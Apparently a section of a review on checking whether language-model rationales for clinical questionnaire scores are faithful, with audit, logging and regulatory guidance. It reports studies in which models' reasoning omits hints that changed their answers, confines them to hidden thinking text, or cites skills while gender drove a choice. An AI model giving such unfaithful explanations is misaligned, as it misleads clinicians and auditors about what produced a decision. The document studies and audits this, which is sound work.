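None of these tests can show that a rationale is complete. Deleting a quoted line can show that it affected the score, but not whether the rationale left out something else that did. The cue test can find an omission, but only one the researcher thought to look for.

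### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give extracts from a text as their reasons, uses two measures based on deleting the extract and on keeping only the extract. Adapted to an item score, they are:

`comprehensiveness = score on the full text − score without the excerpt`

`sufficiency = score on the full text − score on the excerpt alone`

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) sets out the original versions, which use the probability the model assigns to its answer. For a questionnaire item, the expected score (the probability-weighted average) is more convenient because it can change even when the most likely score stays the same.

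In this invented example for the sleep item, the excerpt is "I wake at four most mornings and that's me up", and columns 0 to 3 give the probability of each score.

| Text given to the model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full interview | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Interview without the excerpt | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Excerpt alone | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

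The excerpt does well on both measures. Its comprehensiveness is high (2.3 − 1.1 = 1.2), meaning the score drops when the excerpt is removed. Its sufficiency is low (2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2), which is also good because it means the excerpt alone nearly reproduces the score.

The rule for unmentioned symptoms affects these numbers. If the prompt tells the model to score them as 0, part of the drop to 1.1 may come from that instruction. If the model can abstain, it may return no score once the excerpt is removed, and researchers then have to report how often that happens.

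The ERASER measure differs from evidence sufficiency, which is whether the interview gives enough information to score the item. Suppose a participant says, "I'm just so tired," and the model scores the energy item 2 both from the full interview and from that remark alone. The ERASER measure is then 0, the best possible result. But the remark doesn't show how many days the participant felt tired, so it can't settle whether the score should be 1, 2 or 3.

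### When a patient mentions a symptom more than once

Both measures can mislead when the same information appears in several places. Suppose the participant mentions her early waking three times and the record quotes only the first mention. Deleting that mention leaves the other two, so the expected score might fall only from 2.3 to 2.2. The resulting comprehensiveness of 0.1 makes the quotation look unimportant, although the model may have used it along with the others.

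Sufficiency has the opposite problem. Any one of the three remarks might produce an expected score of 2.1 by itself, so sufficiency would be 0.2 whichever remark the record quoted. The quotation would seem to explain the score well even if the model had relied on a different remark.

Deleting all three remarks together shows whether the score depends on what the participant said about sleep, but not which remark mattered most. Related symptoms can also keep a score up, for example if the participant says elsewhere that she is exhausted by noon.

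*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested Cedar, a system in which a language model predicts outcomes for children with diabetes and cites chart values to support each prediction. Only 4 of the 70,246 cited values failed to match the chart.

The researchers then removed cited values from 110 records to test whether they affected the predictions. Average comprehensiveness for a single citation was only 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1. Removing the top ten citations together changed the prediction by 0.32, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random. The cited values therefore affected the predictions, but removing them only one at a time would have made them look almost irrelevant.

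Palacios and colleagues report a sufficiency of 0.95 on a reversed scale, where higher is better. This figure is easier to reach than it looks because Cedar cited an average of about 29 values for each type 2 prediction, which gives a model much more to work with than two or three quotations from an interview.

### What reasoning models leave out

Much of the research on faithfulness uses misleading cues. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead altered the reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

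Newer models that reason at length also leave out some of what influenced their answers. According to Young, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

Young extended this test to 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the models switched to the hinted answer. In 69.7% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning showed the answer depended on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

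Models acknowledged some types of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%. The rate was 35.5% when the prompt falsely claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. That hint is the closest to clinical scoring, where a prompt may include a patient's earlier scores. Chen, Horga and Escola included such scores in the prompt for one of their BPRS tests.

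However, the 35.5% may be too low. This hint changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the stolen key. Some answers probably changed for unrelated reasons and happened to match the suggestion. These coincidences would make up a larger share of the cases when a hint has little effect.

The rates also depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. Young's other classifier accepted any reasoning that matched certain phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3%, instead of 53.9%. Most of that gap probably comes from reasoning that mentioned the professor without making clear that the opinion had decided the answer.

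In the companion study on thinking tokens, Young searched both the thinking text and the visible answer for words related to the hint. This comparison matters for JSON records because a clinic may store only the visible answer.

| Where the words appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

The hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the visible answer in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers mentioned the hint.

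Someone who read only the visible answers would therefore have missed most of the acknowledged hints. But a short answer may leave out most of the reasoning, so an omission isn't necessarily concealment. The keyword search may also have produced false matches, because it counted "pattern" and "source" as signs of a hint, and such common words could easily appear by chance in a text thousands of tokens long.

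*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the assumption behind these tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence. For example, a professor's suggestion might lead a model to reread a passage and find something it had missed. If the model then bases its answer on that passage without mentioning the suggestion, its reasoning is accurate but incomplete.

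### Tests in medicine

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared what models mentioned in their explanations with what affected their answers. They took 30 medical licensing exam questions about patients and had GPT-4o remove one piece of information at a time, such as a test result or a symptom. They collected 50 answers to each version, then measured how much removing each piece of information changed the answers and how often the explanations implied that it had mattered.

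The faithfulness score is the correlation between those two quantities, so a model scores 1 if its explanations favour the information with the largest effects. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The intervals are wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) and overlap too much to rank the models.

One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused hospital meals. Claude's answers shifted most when the researchers removed the statement that she was alert and oriented on arrival, but its explanations never mentioned that detail. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. A doctor could reasonably accept an explanation based on vital signs and have no reason to suspect that her mental state had mattered more.

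*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 licensing-exam questions, using a JSON format close to a clinical scoring record. Each record contained up to five reasoning steps, each with a reason and an exact quotation, followed by the answer. The researchers then redacted the material for one step at a time from the question and asked it again. Only about 10% of these redactions changed the answer.

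The other 90% of steps may still have contributed to the answers. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can lose one and still reach the answer. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the share of steps that affect the answer.

The paper's claim that deletions helped more often than they harmed is weaker. It compares the share of deletions that corrected a wrong answer with the share that spoiled a right one, and ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers to correct. Overall, the deletions spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected, lowering accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points depending on the model.

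In the same study's hint test, a line that named a wrong option as correct changed between 72% and 82% of answers. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but followed wrong hints about as often as the others did.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They edited the questions in ways such as reversing the severity of a finding, negating a positive statement or removing evidence. For 72.9% of the clinically meaningful edits that should have undermined the answer, the written reasoning didn't reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Corrupting the written reasoning didn't change accuracy, and removing the request for reasoning from the prompt didn't lower it.

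These rates may not carry over to questionnaires. A model may know the answer to an exam question from its training, but it has to use the interview to find out how a particular person has slept for the past two weeks.

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether the rationale shows what produced the score. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes Afolabi and colleagues' deletion test as limited to multiple-choice questions, with no version for free text and a scoring rubric. Lyu and colleagues come fairly close by removing whole themes from their depression system. Removing the theme of mental state lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 74.5%, which shows that the theme is useful on average, but not whether a particular patient's rationale identifies what decided the diagnosis.

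### Whether a checkable argument is enough

An auditor could reply that it doesn't matter how the model arrived at the score, because a rationale could be checked the way a mathematician checks a proof, without knowing how its author came up with it. On this view, the score is justified if the quotation is genuine, concerns the right period and fits the anchor. We don't reject the suicide-risk annotators' labels because they marked the evidence afterwards.

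Reviewers can mostly check a single score against the interview without knowing what produced it. Suppose a participant says she woke at four on nine of the last fourteen days, which scores 2 on the PHQ-8 sleep item. If nothing else in the interview contradicts her, the 2 is correct even if the model based it on her gloomy tone.

But the auditor needs the whole interview. Palacios and colleagues asked two specialists in childhood diabetes to read Cedar's citations and reasoning for 63 cases, without the full chart, and decide which prediction this material supported. Cedar had been wrong in 31 of the cases, and in 29 of those 31 at least one specialist made the same wrong prediction. Some of these errors may have been impossible to foresee, whereas an item score concerns things that have already happened. Still, as with the psychosis-risk summaries, readers can't easily notice evidence the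 model left out.

The evidence also has to fit only one score. "Most mornings", like "most nights" in the invented PHQ-8 record, fits both a 2 and a 3, so something outside the rationale must have determined which one the model chose.

A clinic that wants to predict errors on new patients needs to know what produced the scores, and a good rationale may not show this. Suppose the clinic checks 50 sleep scores and finds a good rationale for each, but the model has been scoring low mood. The scores will be accurate as long as patients with low mood also sleep badly. The model will then overstate the sleep problems of a grieving patient who sleeps well, and the clinic could not have predicted this from the 50 rationales because they were all about sleep.

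Cedar had a weakness of this kind. Palacios and colleagues reviewed its errors in type 2 diabetes and found that it mostly predicted that each child's latest known state would continue, so it is likely to be wrong about children whose condition is about to change. The researchers learned this by comparing many predictions with what later happened, and a sound argument for any one prediction would not have revealed it.

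Checking arguments one at a time is also a poor way to find bias. In an example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders. The model still preferred the woman 70% of the time, though she now had the man's age and qualities. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

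Depression raters can also disagree about whether women and men score differently. The women and men in Lin's sample didn't differ significantly on their own questionnaires, but 14% of the raters produced a significant difference between them. If a model gave women a 3 and men a 2 for the same remark about waking "most mornings", every record could still contain a genuine quotation and a reasonable argument. Someone would find the bias only by comparing women's and men's scores, or by changing the patient's gender in the transcript and running the model again.

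## How clinicians and auditors can review the output

A clinic has to read individual records to find invented details, and compare average scores to find out whether the model scores everyone slightly too high. To catch both problems, it can run software checks on every record, have a clinician review the doubtful ones, re-score a random sample blind, and repeat the process whenever the model or prompt changes.

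### Checks on every record

Software can check every record cheaply. For the PHQ-8, it should confirm that:

- all eight items appear once, each with a whole number from 0 to 3 or "cannot be scored"
- each quotation occurs in the transcript, in a line the participant spoke
- every score above 0 has at least one quotation that passed the search
- the total equals the sum that code calculates from the items
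- the category matches the total, or is blank if missing items could change it

In their psychosis-risk study, Zhu and colleagues similarly checked the schema, the range of each score and the consistency of each record. When a record fails a check, the software should flag it and keep the original.

The invented PHQ-8 record with a total of 9 would pass all five checks, even though its sleep score is doubtful.

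### Sending doubtful records to a clinician

Records with missing items should go to a clinician whenever the missing scores could change the category. The clinician, unlike the model, can ask the patient. Records should also go to a clinician if an item about suicidal thoughts is scored above 0 or has no score.

Clinicians also need to review totals near a cut-off, and the clinic can use the model's measured error to decide how wide a range to review. Qwen 2.5 72B's average error on the MADRS is about 4 points, so a clinic using it with a cut-off of 20 might review every total from 16 to 24. That range would still miss a patient whose true total is 21 but whose total from the model is 15. A wider range is safer but takes more of the clinicians' time.

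This step can't find a confident error far from the cut-off, and Lin's raters often disagreed about people with very low totals.

### Re-scoring a random sample blind

The clinic should draw a random sample from all its records, including those that passed every check. Reviewers should score each sampled record before seeing the model's score, because they may simply agree with the model if they see its score first.

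1. The reviewer reads the full transcript and scores the items with the rubric, without seeing the model's record.
2. The reviewer then opens the record and compares each rationale with the transcript.
3. Software compares the two sets of scores item by item and reports whether the model's tend to be higher or lower.
4. A second reviewer scores some of the same transcripts, which shows how often two people disagree.

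A clinic with several sites should sample output from each one. Zhu and colleagues compared how often Llama 3.3 70B detected symptoms at different research sites. At 58% of the sites, the rate differed by more than 10 percentage points from the rate at Melbourne, the largest site. The gap was 38 points at Hartford, although the 95% interval ran from 11 to 66. A sample drawn mostly from Melbourne could easily have missed these differences.

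The reviewer has to read the transcript because a genuine quotation can leave out context that gives an ordinary explanation for what the person said, as in the example of the student with loud headphones.

In 0.8% of the psychosis-risk summaries, the experts found moderate omissions of this kind, such as not clarifying that an experience was within the normal range or not mentioning drug use around the time a symptom began. Another 1.0% had minor omissions, for example about frequency. None of the summaries left out a safety concern that the patient had raised.

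### How many records to sample

In the same review, 2.7% of the summaries contained an invented detail that affected the score. If a clinic's model makes such errors at the same rate, the chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one is:

`chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.027)^n`

With 110 records, 0.973 multiplied by itself 110 times is 0.049, so the chance is about 95%.

In this calculation, a "record" is one symptom's score and rationale, because that is what the experts reviewed. A complete PHQ-8 contains eight records, so 14 patients would supply 112. But if one confusing interview leads to several errors, those 112 records provide less information than 112 records from different patients would. Drawing one record from each of 110 patients avoids this problem but requires much more reading.

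The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every invented detail. If the reviewer catches four out of five, the clinic needs to review 138 records for a 95% chance of finding one. The 2.7% is uncertain because it comes from only about 13 summaries. If the true rate is 1.5%, the required sample rises to about 200 even with a perfect reviewer.

Reviewers can find an error in a sample that is too small to measure how common such errors are. The table shows what a clinic could conclude from 110 records.

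| Errors found | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.02% to 5.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.6% to 7.8% |

A clinic that finds one error knows its model makes them, but the rate could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 25. To measure a rate near 2.7% to within about one percentage point, it would need roughly 1,000 records. A small clinic could collect that many over time, as long as it doesn't change the model or prompt.

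### After a change of model or prompt

A clinic can keep a fixed set of transcripts that clinicians have already scored, and run both the old and new versions of the scoring system on it. It should compare item scores as well as totals, because errors in different items can cancel out. It then needs a fresh random sample of transcripts, since someone may have adjusted the new prompt to do well on the fixed set.

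Lin's results for a compressed model suggest that software updates count as changes too. A company can also change a hosted model without renaming it, so a clinic that uses one should rerun the fixed set at regular intervals. The clinic should also recheck any cut-off it adjusted for the old version.

### What to log

If a patient or doctor questions a score months later, an auditor needs to know exactly what went into the model and what happened to its answer.

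| What to keep | Details | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript version | The exact text sent, with speaker labels and any redactions | Someone may have corrected the transcript since |
| Model version | Full name and version, date of the run, software and any compression | The same name can cover models that behave differently |
| Prompt | Full wording, rubric, schema, worked examples and any earlier scores | Retrieved examples can differ for every patient |
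| Settings | Randomness, token limit and whether software enforced the schema | Enforcement can turn an abstention into a number |
| Raw output | The answer before any edits, plus the thinking text if available | The final record may contain a rewritten rationale |
| Retries and repairs | Every rejected attempt, every edit and the reason for it | The model may first have returned "cannot be scored" |
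| Later decisions | The cut-off used and any changes by a clinician | The final category may not be the model's |

An auditor can use this log to trace how a score was produced, but may not be able to reproduce it, because the provider may have withdrawn the model. The log also contains another copy of a private conversation, so it needs the same protection as the patient's notes. AI Psychiatrist logs only hashes of rejected quotations, which protects privacy but prevents an auditor from checking them.

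### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A clinician's review protects patients only if the clinician notices when the model is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The explanations were images highlighting the areas of the X-ray behind the AI's prediction.

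| Help from the AI | Change in clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. Biased AI predictions lowered it considerably, and adding explanations recovered only about two percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the lungs or heart, which should have alerted the clinicians to a problem.

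Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found a similar reason for caution in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They showed 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. The recommendations, correct and incorrect ones combined, did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. Clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation chose less accurately than they did with no recommendation.

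Neither experiment tested a written rationale beside a questionnaire score, and such a rationale could help or hinder review. A quotation gives the clinician something to look up, which a highlighted X-ray doesn't. But a busy reader may find a fluent rationale convincing enough to skip that check. Running the hidden-score and altered-score comparison with clinicians under ordinary time pressure would test this more directly.

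### The US test for decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A federal law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the law's four criteria are, and software has to meet all of them:

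1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended use, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing information. If a symptom nobody mentioned were scored 0 without being marked as unmentioned, the clinician would not see a gap they need to know about.

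The guidance gives no example of a language model scoring a questionnaire, but its other examples suggest how the agency might treat one.

| What the tool does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests item scores to a clinician from a text transcript and shows the basis | Possibly exempt | It could meet all four criteria |
| Gives a clinician only the label "moderate depression" | Probably a device | The clinician can't review the basis |
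| Analyses the patient's tone of voice | Probably a device | The FDA counts software that diagnoses illness from recorded coughs or speech as analysing a signal |
| Alerts staff to an immediate suicide risk | Probably a device | The clinician has too little time to review the basis |
| Gives a patient recommendations based on the scores | A device | The exemption covers only tools for health professionals |

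The first row is uncertain because a severity category could count as a specific diagnostic output, which fails the third criterion. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. "Mild" and "moderate" may both be reasonable for a patient near a cut-off, so it isn't clear that this policy would apply.

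The word "urgent" is also open to interpretation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved its discussion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't define them.

A written rationale alone may not satisfy the fourth criterion. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because clinicians can't see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". That wording is closer to faithfulness than to score support, so even a well-supported score might not be enough. In another example, software that ranks depression treatments fails because clinicians can't read the full studies it relies on or see which ones best match the patient.

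### The EU's logging and oversight duties

The EU's AI Act imposes its main logging and human-oversight duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the European Commission's guidance on AI in medical devices, explains this classification. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, an AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses products) must examine it. That covers devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, but not the simplest devices in class I.

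A tool that scores patient interviews to inform diagnosis or treatment would probably be a medical device in class IIa or above, and therefore high-risk. Another law firm, King & Spalding, notes that most AI medical devices fall into these classes. A tool that only scores archived interviews for research, with no effect on anyone's care, probably isn't a medical device.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to August 2, 2028 for medical devices and similar products. Systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses must comply from December 2, 2027. That list includes emotion recognition, so a tool that infers a patient's feelings from their voice or face might have to meet the earlier date.

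Once the rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to these duties, suggests testing explanations on the people who will use them, which would be sensible for rationales too.

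Clinicians who are aware of automation bias may still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. A clinic that uses one must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Six months may be too short for questionnaire scores, because someone comparing a patient's depression scores over two years would need the earlier logs to tell whether the scores differed because the patient had changed or only because the model had.

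Two provisions of the European Union's July regulation could weaken these duties. The first lets the Commission limit some of them, including those on logging and oversight design, where medical-device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify these cases. Under the second, a system on the market before the 2028 date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Replacing the language model could well count as a significant change.

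### What TRIPOD-LLM asks researchers to report

Clinics choosing a tool depend on what researchers publish about it. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical studies. Several match the log described above. Researchers should report:

- the model's name, version and last training date, plus the date they ran it if the model is closed
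- how they designed and selected the prompt, and which data they used to develop it
- settings such as randomness and token limits
- the model's original output and the output after processing
- the qualifications of any human assessors, their instructions and how well they agreed
- the intended user and the level of human oversight

Reporting both the original and the processed output shows readers how much the results depended on repair. Zhu and colleagues followed the guideline, so readers can see that most of Phi-3 medium's answers were unusable before repair.

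The checklist has weaker requirements for rationales. Its item on the quality of generated text, which covers accuracy, relevance and types of error, applies to tasks such as summarisation and long-form question answering, but not to classification, where the model assigns predefined labels. Researchers who treat questionnaire scoring as classification could therefore complete the checklist without testing whether any rationale supports its score.
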